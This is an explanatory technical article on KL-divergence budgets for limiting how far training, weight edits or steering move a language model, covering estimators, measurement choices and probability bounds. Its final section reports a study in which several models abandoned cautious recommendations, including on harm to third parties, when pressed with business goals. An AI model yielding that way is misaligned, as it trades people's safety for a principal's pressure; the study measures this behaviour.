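# KL divergence as a budget for changing a language model, and its limits as a measure of footprint

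## What a KL budget is

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Any deliberate change to the model, or intervention, shifts some of them. The intervention can be further training, an edit to the weights or an adjustment to the internal activations while the model runs. A KL budget is an upper limit on that shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares the changed model's probability distribution with the original's. Developers set such limits when they want a model to gain one property and otherwise stay the same.

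A KL budget needs a numerical limit, a set of inputs to measure on, and a choice of which of the two models comes first in the comparison. The inputs and the order have to be stated because both affect the measured divergence.

### How a model assigns probabilities, and what changes them

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, to write more cheerful fiction. At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Software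 draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, either on further examples or with a reward for outputs that people or programs rate highly. It adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that turn text into logits, in small steps, and usually adjusts a great many of them. A weight edit directly changes a chosen group of weights, typically to replace one fact or remove one habit. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that adds the vector just before the last layer, so a vector $u$ moves the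 logits by exactly $Wu$, where $W$ is that layer's matrix of weights. Changing a sampling setting also counts as an intervention. For example, dividing every logit by 0.7, a common way to make output less random, raises a probability of 0.8 in a two-word choice to about 0.88.

These methods work in very different ways, but they all produce a new list of next-token probabilities, so one measure can be used for all of them.

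### The divergence of a single choice

For one next-token choice, with $\pi$ for the changed model and $\rho$ for the original, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i \pi(i)\,\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\rho(i)}$$

KL divergence is the average, across tokens, of the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one, with each token weighted by its new probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

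Suppose that the original model, at the point where it describes a dinner, picks "good" with probability 0.8 and "great" with probability 0.2, and that an intervention moves the pair to 0.7 and 0.3. With the changed model first, the cost is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}\approx -0.0935+0.1216\approx 0.028 \text{ nats}$$

(With the original model first, the KL divergence would be 0.026.) Individual terms can be negative, as the one for "good" is, but the sum cannot. It is zero only if the two distributions give every token the same probability.

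Larger shifts use disproportionately more of the budget. Going from 0.8/0.2 to an even split uses 0.22 nats, about eight times as much for three times the shift. Swapping the two probabilities, so that "great" has 0.8, uses 0.83 nats.

### From tokens to whole responses

People mostly care about responses, and here KL has a convenient property, the chain rule. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response $y$ is a sum over tokens:

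$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and everything before token $t$. Now average both sides over responses that the changed model writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, the sequence-level KL. On the right, the term for token $t$ depends on nothing that comes after $t$, so the later tokens drop out of its average. Hold the beginning of the text fixed and average over token $t$ alone, and the term becomes the KL of that one choice, the token-level KL. What remains is an average over beginnings:

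$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A hundred choices like the one about dinner therefore add up to about 2.8 nats over a response, and a thousand add up to about 28. The claim that an intervention "stayed under 3 nats" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure is per token or per response, and how long the responses were.

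The expectation is taken over partial responses written by the changed model. Take a two-token response whose first token is the dinner choice. Suppose the two models assign the same probabilities to the second token after "good", but differ by 0.5 nats after "great". The changed model produces "great" 30% of the time, so the total is 0.028 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.18 nats. The original model produces "great" only 20% of the time, so scoring both models on its text would give about 0.13 nats. The results differ because changing early tokens also changes the contexts in which later tokens are chosen. Entesari and colleagues measured their method on the original model's text, and note that the resulting figure is not the sequence-level KL.

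### Budget and penalty

Under a hard KL budget, training maximises the expected reward while keeping $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)\le\delta$, with no penalty for divergence within that limit. With a KL penalty, training instead maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. This sets no fixed limit, so training can still produce a large divergence if it raises the expected reward enough.

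The Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, connects them. Move the constraint into the objective with a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\delta\big)$$

For a given $\beta$ the piece $\beta\delta$ is a constant, and dropping it leaves the KL penalty. So if someone picks the $\beta$ at which the best model spends exactly $\delta$, the penalty and the budget have the same solution. That solution has a simple form, provided that the model can represent any distribution at all:

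$$\pi(y)\propto\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a rescaling makes the total come to one.

In the dinner example, if "great" has a reward of 1 and "good" a reward of 0, setting $\beta\approx1.86$ multiplies the odds of "great" by about 1.71. Its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.43, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A penalty weight of 1.86 and a budget of 0.028 nats therefore give the same model. The multiplier $\beta$ is also the rate at which expected reward grows with the budget, so a small increase in the budget at this point would raise expected reward by about 1.86 per nat.

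If the reward doubles and nothing else changes, the model stays at 0.7/0.3 under the hard budget. Under the penalty, the probability of "great" rises to 0.42 and the divergence more than quadruples, to 0.129 nats. Without the reward and the resulting divergence, a reader can infer almost nothing from a published $\beta$ about how far a model moved.

No one knows the matching $\beta$ in advance, either. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. This is closer to a budget than a fixed $\beta$ is, though the divergence can still overshoot the target during training. Their targets, over continuations of 24 tokens, were 6 nats for a model that wrote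 vivid description and 10 nats for one that wrote cheerfully. Ten nats over 24 tokens is about 0.4 nats per token, roughly fifteen times the divergence in the dinner example.

### Why KL

KL is used for this budget instead of other measures that compare two distributions partly because of its chain rule, which lets a designer divide a response-level budget among tokens and know that the per-token amounts add up to the total.

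KL divergence is also easy to compute. A language model produces a logit for every token, so the token-level KL can be calculated exactly, without sampling. If $z$ is the original logits, $d$ is the change in them and $A$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, the divergence is $A(z)-A(z+d)$ plus the average of $d$ under the changed model. For the dinner choice that is 0.405 − 0.377, which is again 0.028. Only the sequence-level KL requires sampling, because there are too many possible beginnings to list. The usual way to estimate it is to score text written by the changed model with both models and average the result over many responses. This requires keeping a copy of the original model.

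Finally, the divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are unchanged on the inputs measured. Changes there cannot cancel each other out, as they can in a comparison of average scores. But the divergence is still zero if the model behaves differently only on inputs that were not measured. KL also doesn't measure changes inside the network that leave the probabilities the same, such as adding the same constant to every logit.

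### Where the practice came from

KL limits entered deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by reward, as a way to keep training stable. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and too large an update can ruin a policy that was working. Their theory recommended a KL penalty, but the recommended weight would have made learning very slow, and they found a lighter weight hard to choose reliably. They instead set a hard limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence of each update. In the theory, the limit applied to every situation, but checking them all was impractical, so they limited the average.

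The experiments in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" are decent evidence for using a KL budget rather than a penalty. The paper's method, which sets a hard limit on KL divergence, solved every task. Natural gradient, an older and very similar method that uses a fixed penalty weight instead, did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards, even after a search for its best step size. The experiments used small networks in a physics simulator, so they only suggest that budgets would also work better for language models.

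The name "trust region" refers to the set of policies within the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it with the new policy first in the KL divergence, whereas Schulman and colleagues had put the old one first, so papers have switched direction without much comment since the method's early days. It matters more here that a trust region surrounds the latest policy and moves with it, so a thousand updates, each within 0.01, can end very far from the start. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the hard constraint with a penalty or a clipping rule on the probability ratios, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, but it also anchors each update to the latest policy.

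In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that had learned to write melodies from data. They wanted to add rules of music theory as a reward without losing what it had learned. Earlier work had let reward training overwrite the original model, so they kept a frozen copy and penalized the new model for its KL divergence from that copy, an idea from a branch of control theory called KL control. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's. When the team applied the same method to strings that encode drug-like molecules, a higher percentage of the outputs described valid molecules.

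Ziegler and colleagues applied this to a large language model in 2019, with a reward learned from people's choices among four continuations. They used the KL penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the text within the range where the learned reward was still reliable. The human raters judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For the fiction tasks, their original model was a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on novels and whose probabilities they had sharpened with a temperature setting. They measured their 6 and 10 nats from that model.

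In a test with a known reward, models with a larger divergence scored higher but wrote less natural text. This pattern makes a KL budget attractive as a safeguard, and it may lead people to assume that a model with a small divergence has changed only a little.

The arithmetic alone gives reason to doubt it. About 2.8 nats covers a hundred mild nudges like the one in the dinner example, but it could also cover three complete reversals at 0.83 each. The total doesn't show which of the two happened, or whether the reversals fell on words that mattered. An accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work also gives reason for doubt. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward while training still held the model close to natural language, and overnight the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text from any starting passage, even an innocent one. The pull towards natural text kept the output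 fluent but did not constrain its content, though the run may have moved many nats from the original model, since a penalty doesn't cap divergence.

More recent evidence shows that a large change in what a model can do can depend on a few dozen words per answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with automatically checkable rewards. In one version of the trained model, predictions had barely changed at more than 98% of token positions. When the team had the original model write the answers but took fewer than 4% of the tokens from the trained one, accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. The team used a bounded, symmetric relative of KL, so the result doesn't show how many nats of KL the gain required.

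A KL budget limits a sum of log-ratios, but its users want to limit the footprint, which is everything an intervention changes in the model's behaviour, intended or not. The budget's usefulness depends on whether a small sum implies a small footprint.

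## Choosing which divergence to measure

Two papers can report the same KL divergence of 0.1 nats for interventions of very different sizes. Besides the order of the models and the choice of prompts, the figure depends on which token positions count, where the comparison text comes from, and how the researchers average the results. Each of these choices can change the figure severalfold.

### Which model comes first

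Suppose that the original model chooses between two tokens at even odds, and an intervention moves the choice to 0.99 and 0.01. With the changed model first, the divergence is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

With the original model first, it is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

The gap comes from the token that the intervention nearly removed. Its log-ratio is large in both sums, but its weight is 0.01 when the changed model comes first and 0.5 when the original does. If the intervention moves the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence with the changed model first rises only to 0.69, just short of its ceiling of ln 2, while the divergence with the original model first rises to 2.76 and has no ceiling.

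Putting the changed model first therefore penalizes new outputs, and putting the original first penalizes lost ones. If an intervention raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the divergence is 1.06 nats with the changed model first and only 0.11 with the original first. If it lowers the probability from one in ten to one in a million, the two figures swap. Putting the changed model first therefore suits someone who worries that a model will start to do something it almost never did, while putting the original first suits someone who worries that it will drop a warning it used to give. A budget can also limit both divergences.

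The original-first figure can even be infinite. *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025), a blog post on the mathematics, points out that an outcome adds nothing to the sum if the first distribution gives it zero probability, however much probability the second gives it, but makes the sum infinite if only the second gives it zero. Some common sampling settings make the original-first figure infinite because they cut off all but the most likely tokens.

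Training penalties usually put the changed model first. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on training with human feedback, describes this penalty as punishing the model for putting probability where the original would not. This order is also convenient because training already samples text from the changed model. Work on steering and editing often uses the opposite order, as do the three papers from 2026 discussed below. It is safer to write out the order than to call it "forward" or "reverse", because papers use these names inconsistently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses "reverse" for the divergence with the changed model first, while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for the one with the original first.

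The order of the two distributions hardly matters when the change is small, because both directions of the KL divergence then reduce to the same quadratic function. In the dinner example, the divergence was 0.028 nats in one direction and 0.026 in the other. But the average can be small even when a few tokens have very large shifts, and the order matters a great deal at those tokens.

### Which prompts and positions

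A budget measured on unrelated text limits side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ways of steering three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters towards truthfulness or positive sentiment. They set every steering vector to the same divergence on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, so that no vector could score better merely by disturbing the model more. They warn that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption on the task.

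KL measured on the task's own prompts includes both the change the developer wants and unintended changes. A tight budget there can stop the intervention from working, and a loose one reveals little about side effects. Prompts close to an edit show whether the change spreads to places where it should or shouldn't apply. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) wrote 3,000 counterfactual facts into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the divergence on the edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated prompts.

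The choice of positions can matter even more. On the edited prompts, Jeong and colleagues found a divergence of 4.94 nats where their model predicted the new answer and 0.03 nats within the prompt. A rival method had almost the same divergence at the answer, 4.96 nats, but 3.47 nats within the prompt. Measuring only the answer positions would have made the two methods look about equally invasive.

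Sadeghi and Becker measured only the next token after each neutral sentence. This requires just one pass through each model per sentence and no generation, but it misses whatever the intervention does further into a response. Multiplying the result by the number of tokens doesn't give a response-level budget, because the divergence often varies from token to token.

One can also leave the intended answer out of the comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, altered internal features that affect whether a model continues a sentence with "is" or "are". For one measure, they removed both words from the vocabulary, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compared those. Suppose "is" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "are" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while all other words keep their small probabilities.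 The ordinary KL is 0.21 nats, but the KL without the two answers is zero because the other words' probabilities did not change.

This separates side effects from the intended change, but it misses changes in the other words' total probability. If that total rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and the words kept their relative proportions, the figure would still be zero, though the model would have almost stopped using either verb. Zhang and colleagues tried matching interventions on this measure, rescaling alternatives until their answer-excluded KL equalled that of a reference intervention. This brought the alternatives' effects on the answer closer to the reference for subject–verb agreement, but took them further away for the choice between "himself" and "herself".

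### Whose text comes before each token

In the two-token example from the previous section, the total was about 0.18 nats on the changed model's text and 0.13 on the original's. The gap can be far larger. Suppose the original model opens 99% of its replies to some request with a refusal, and an intervention cuts this to 50%. The opening choice contributes 1.61 nats on the changed model's text and 0.64 on the original's. Suppose also that the two models write identical refusals, but their other replies diverge by 20 nats after the opening, whichever model's text is used. These other replies make up half of the changed model's text, which adds 10 nats, but only 1% of the original's, which adds 0.2. The totals are about 11.6 and 0.8 nats.

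The chain rule averages per-token KL over text from whichever model comes first. For a sequence-level KL with the original model first, the text therefore has to come from the original model. Averaging over text from the second model, or from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or the model answers in a dataset, can still give a useful measurement, but it is not the KL divergence between the two models' responses in either direction.

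Using the original model's text is practical because a developer can generate it once and reuse it for every candidate intervention. Entesari and colleagues do this for their steering method and prove a limit on the resulting error. For a given steering vector at each position, the limit on the error in the estimated divergence it adds is proportional to the combined length of the vectors added at earlier positions. The divergence itself grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. Halving every vector therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter and the limit on the error to about an eighth.

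So for weak steering, the original model's text is probably good enough. For strong steering, the proof guarantees little, because its limit contains the square root of the vocabulary size, about 224 for GPT-2, and Entesari and colleagues note that their approximation is only reliable for small interventions.

### How to average

If two responses each have a divergence of 5 nats, and one is 10 tokens long and the other 990, the average per response is 5 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, or 0.01 nats per token. Computing each response's per-token average first, then averaging the two, gives about 0.25 nats per token. A paper could reasonably call either of the last two figures "mean per-token KL", and they differ by a factor of about 25.

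Per-token averages also fall when responses get longer. If an intervention makes a model add a thousand tokens that the original model would have written almost identically, the average drops even though the earlier changes remain. Summing over each response avoids this problem but makes long responses look worse than short ones, so sums need a stated maximum length.

Averaging over prompts can hide a serious change in a small part of the model's use. If 99 prompts show no divergence and one shows 10 nats, the mean is 0.1 nats, the same as if every prompt showed 0.1. A budget of 0.1 nats on the mean permits both cases. Allowing the second but not the first requires another limit, on either the worst prompt's divergence or a high percentile across prompts.

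### Estimating the divergence from samples

John Schulman, the first author of "Trust Region Policy Optimization", compared three ways to estimate KL from samples in a short note that training software now widely follows. For a sample drawn from the changed model, let $r$ be its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one. The three estimators in Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) are

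$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r$$

The plain log-ratio $k_1$ comes directly from the definition. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true divergence, but single samples vary widely and many are negative. $k_2$ squares the logarithm, which makes every sample positive and reduces the variation but adds some bias.

To get $k_3$, Schulman added $r-1$ to the plain log-ratio. This term averages zero over samples from the changed model, so it adds no bias. It tends to be high when $k_1$ is low and low when $k_1$ is high, which cancels much of the variation. And because $\ln r$ is never greater than $r-1$, no sample can be negative. For the dinner example, where the true divergence is 0.028 nats, the estimators behave as follows:

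| Estimator | If the sample is "good" | If the sample is "great" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.134 | 0.405 | 0.028 | 0.247 |
| $k_2$ | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| $k_3$ | 0.009 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for the other two. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. At a true divergence of 0.5, it would take about 400 with $k_1$ and 290 with $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ grew from 0.2% to 25% of the true value. In these tests $k_3$ was the best choice, but most of its advantage over $k_1$ was gone at the larger divergence.

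The $k_3$ form can do much worse than the plain log-ratio with language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured how far it had moved, using 512 prompts and up to 4,000 responses for each. The divergence was 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.16. The $k_3$ form, applied to whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

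The trouble came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model almost never wrote. When the trained model did produce one, $r$ was enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability and found that the variance may be unbounded for some prompts. Training code usually applies $k_3$ to each token and sums the results, which should help because the ratio for one token is usually much closer to 1 than the ratio for a whole response.

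Amini and colleagues recommend a method that is a better default for checking a budget. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, given the text so far, and add up the results. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of the plain log-ratio. In their test the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so about half as many responses would give the same accuracy. The method adds little computation, but the software has to handle the full list of probabilities at each position instead of one number per token, which was one of Schulman's reasons for wanting a sampling estimator.

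All of these estimators require samples written by the changed model. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that computes $k_3$, warns that on other text the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. In the dinner example, the two directions are 0.028 and 0.026, but averaging $k_3$ over the original model's choices gives 0.022. The same mistake with $k_1$ gives −0.026. KL can't be negative, so a negative average over many samples alerts whoever runs the test, whereas the $k_3$ error looks like an ordinary result.

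### Using an estimator as a training loss

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which is how the divergence changes as each weight changes. A good estimate of the divergence doesn't always give a good estimate of its gradient. The weights affect both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model writes that response. When a program differentiates an estimate based on responses already drawn, it accounts only for the change in the log-ratios.

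Tang and Munos worked out how this affects each estimator. The gradient of $k_1$ averages to zero, so a penalty built this way adds noise without holding the model near the original. The gradient of $k_3$ is correct for the KL divergence with the original model first. Only $k_2$, whose value is biased, has the right gradient for the divergence with the changed model first. Two later papers, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), derive the same results, and the second proposes a hybrid that uses $k_3$ for the reported value and the gradient of $k_2$ for training.

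The difference grows with the size of the shift. In the dinner example, the correct gradient with respect to the log-odds of "great" is 0.113, and the $k_3$ gradient is 0.100. For the choice that moved from even odds to 0.99 and 0.01, the correct gradient is 0.045 and the $k_3$ gradient is 0.49, so $k_3$ pulls back towards the original almost eleven times as strongly. About 99% of that pull comes from the 1% of samples in which the rare token appears, and a small batch is likely to contain no such samples.

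Experiments by Tang and Munos are consistent with this. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and it stayed close to the original. The $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient achieved about the same reward for a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the divergence started out large. The correct gradient steadily reduced it, while the $k_3$ loss made little progress. The divergence fell even faster when they accounted for each token's effect on later ones, which token-by-token losses leave out.

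Many developers avoid differentiating the estimate by subtracting it from the reward as a plain number. Shah and colleagues show that for $k_1$ this gives the correct gradient for whole responses. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each arrangement:

| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ subtracted from the reward | Yes | Stable |
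| $k_1$ in the loss | No | Sometimes unstable |
| $k_3$ subtracted from the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | No | Stable |

The last arrangement is the one popularised by GRPO, a widely used method for training models to reason. Shah and colleagues got better test results by subtracting $k_1$ from the reward instead. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. The other model gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Some of the gain may come from a difference in penalty strength, because the two arrangements penalise different divergences and the same weight can constrain a model more in one than in the other.

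All of this makes a published penalty weight even less informative. A training log may show a correct changed-first KL, estimated with $k_3$, while the loss pushes down the KL in the other direction. The best model under that loss doesn't follow the exponential formula from the previous section. To find out whether a model stayed within a budget, someone has to measure the finished model.

### What a stated budget has to specify

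Someone outside the team can check a budget if it comes with the following details. The entries on the right are examples, and other choices can be just as good.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Original model | A named version, sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off |
| Order | Changed model first |
| Prompts | 500 published prompts, in the model's chat format |
| Text | Four responses per prompt, written by the changed model, up to 512 tokens each |
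| Positions | Every token of the response, including the end marker |
| Calculation | Exact KL over the vocabulary at each position, in nats |
| Averaging | Sum over each response, then average over responses, then over prompts |
| Limit | A mean of 3 nats |

The chat format belongs on the list because models can respond very differently with and without it. Sadeghi and Becker used plain prompts on models trained for chat, while Shah and colleagues reported their starting model's scores both ways. If the developer trained against the published prompts, the checker also needs new prompts from the same source.

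The budget should specify how much sampling error is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 3 nats and a test finds a mean of 2.9 with a standard error of 0.2, calculated across prompts because responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The true mean could easily be 3.2, so the test doesn't establish that the model is within the limit. Bringing the upper end of the 95% confidence interval down to 3 nats would take a standard error of about 0.05, and so sixteen times as many prompts. It is usually easier to aim for a mean well below the limit.

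## What a budget of a given size allows

If a model is within a given KL budget of the original, such as 3 nats, information theory limits how differently it can behave, whatever kind of intervention changed it. These limits are tight for budgets of a few hundredths of a nat, but they rule out very little for budgets of several nats, such as the 6 and 10 that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

### From responses to yes/no tests

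Suppose that someone checks every response for a property, such as whether it contains medical advice. The check reduces each model's distribution over responses to a single probability of "yes", which is $p$ for the changed model and $q$ for the original. The divergence between these two-way distributions is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

By the data-processing inequality, this is never larger than the divergence between the whole responses:

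$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

This follows from the chain rule. Adding the verdict to each response leaves the total divergence unchanged, because the same check is applied to both models' responses. The chain rule splits that total into the divergence of the verdict and the average divergence of the responses once the verdict is known. Neither part can be negative, so the divergence of the verdict can't exceed the total.

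Suppose the original model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The full divergence is 0.102 nats. It falls to 0.082 nats if we record only whether the response was the first one, and to zero if we record only whether it was the third.

The check may involve chance, as when a person or another language model does the grading, as long as it treats both models' responses alike. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) also gives a version for scores between 0 and 1, with each model's average score in place of $p$ and $q$. Unlike a list of benchmark scores, a KL budget therefore limits the result of every possible check at once, including checks nobody has thought of.

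### How far a probability can move

Pinsker's inequality turns the budget into percentage points:

$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)}$$

A budget of 0.02 nats keeps the probability of every event within 10 percentage points of its original value. Statisticians call the largest change in any event's probability the total variation distance. This distance is the same whichever model comes first, so the guarantee holds for a budget on the KL divergence in either order.

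*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof that $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$. For a fixed $q$, the second derivative of $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is never less than 4. The function and its slope are both zero at $p=q$, so integrating twice gives the bound. The data-processing inequality extends the bound to whole responses.

An intervention can come close to this limit. Moving a fair coin from 50% to 60% heads takes 0.0201 nats, and *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) uses slightly biased coins to show that the constant in Pinsker's inequality cannot be improved. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) shows that if the original distribution is fixed and its outcomes divide into two equally likely groups, the least divergence that moves it a small distance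 is about what the inequality requires. A model that can write many different responses to a prompt will usually nearly meet this condition. A budget of 0.02 nats then allows the probability of some event to change by almost 10 percentage points, though that event may be of no interest.

At 2.8 nats, the total for a hundred choices like the one about dinner, Pinsker's formula gives 1.18. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this is no limit at all, and the same is true of any budget from 2 nats up. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists next to Pinsker's, still gives a limit at these sizes:

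$$|p-q|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)}}$$

For 2.8 nats it comes to about 0.97. An event could go from 1% to 98% without breaking it.

| Budget (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 31 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 63 points |
| 1 | 71 points | 80 points |
| 2.8 | no limit | 97 points |
| 6 | no limit | 99.9 points |

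The two limits cross at about 1.59 nats. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, notes that a bound by Vajda is slightly tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber everywhere, but the difference is too small to make the limit useful for a budget of several nats.

### Reversing a decision

Some changes matter because they cross a threshold. Suppose a model chooses option B over option A with probability $p_0$, which is above one half. Taking away B's majority requires at least the divergence that brings the choice to even odds:

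$$\mathrm{kl}(\tfrac12\,\|\,p_0)=-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p_0(1-p_0)\big)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two options, A and B, and favors B. Raising the probability of A to 50% takes about 0.005 nats if the original model chose B 55% of the time, 0.51 if it chose B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in the original probability of A adds only about 1.15 nats. A budget of 3 nats per response is therefore enough to make A the more likely choice in one decision where the original model chose B 999 times in 1,000.

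Those figures are for KL(changed ‖ original). In the other direction, KL(original ‖ changed), moving to even odds takes at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however close to 0 or 1 the original probability was.

Even 0.005 nats can have a large effect if the software always takes the most likely option instead of sampling. Lowering B's probability from 55% to just under 50% then changes the answer every time. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it covers checks on a randomly drawn output, while the choice of the most likely option depends on the probabilities themselves. A budget measured at ordinary sampling settings therefore gives no guarantee for software that always takes the most likely option.

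*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026, Bank for International Settlements) used the reversal budget to study how firmly models hold to their advice on business decisions. Each of 20 scenarios offered a cautious option, in line with the values that AI companies train for, and another that served a business goal. In one, tests at a food company find contamination that is legal but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the levels or halt production to find the source. Park asked each model 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

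The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the cautious option if the choice was put in neutral terms, but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
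|---|---|---|
| Llama before instruction training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after instruction training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The instruction-trained Llama reversed its choice less often in scenarios that required a larger budget. At least one pressure reversed its choice in two of the four scenarios that needed less than 0.3 nats, two of the six that needed between 0.3 and 1, and none of the nine that needed more. Reversals also varied by subject. Only the untrained Llama reversed a choice about physical safety or honesty, while GPT-5 mini reversed its choice in 78% of cases about harm to third parties and Claude in 11%.

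The study is good evidence that confident recommendations are hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that a KL budget is the reason. The reversal budget rises with the model's starting confidence, so any other measure of confidence would put the scenarios in the same order. Park also estimated the budgets from 50 answers per scenario. When asked in neutral terms, GPT-5 mini and Claude gave the cautious answer every time. That result is compatible with a true probability as low as about 93%, so Park could establish only that their reversal budgets were at least 0.66 nats.

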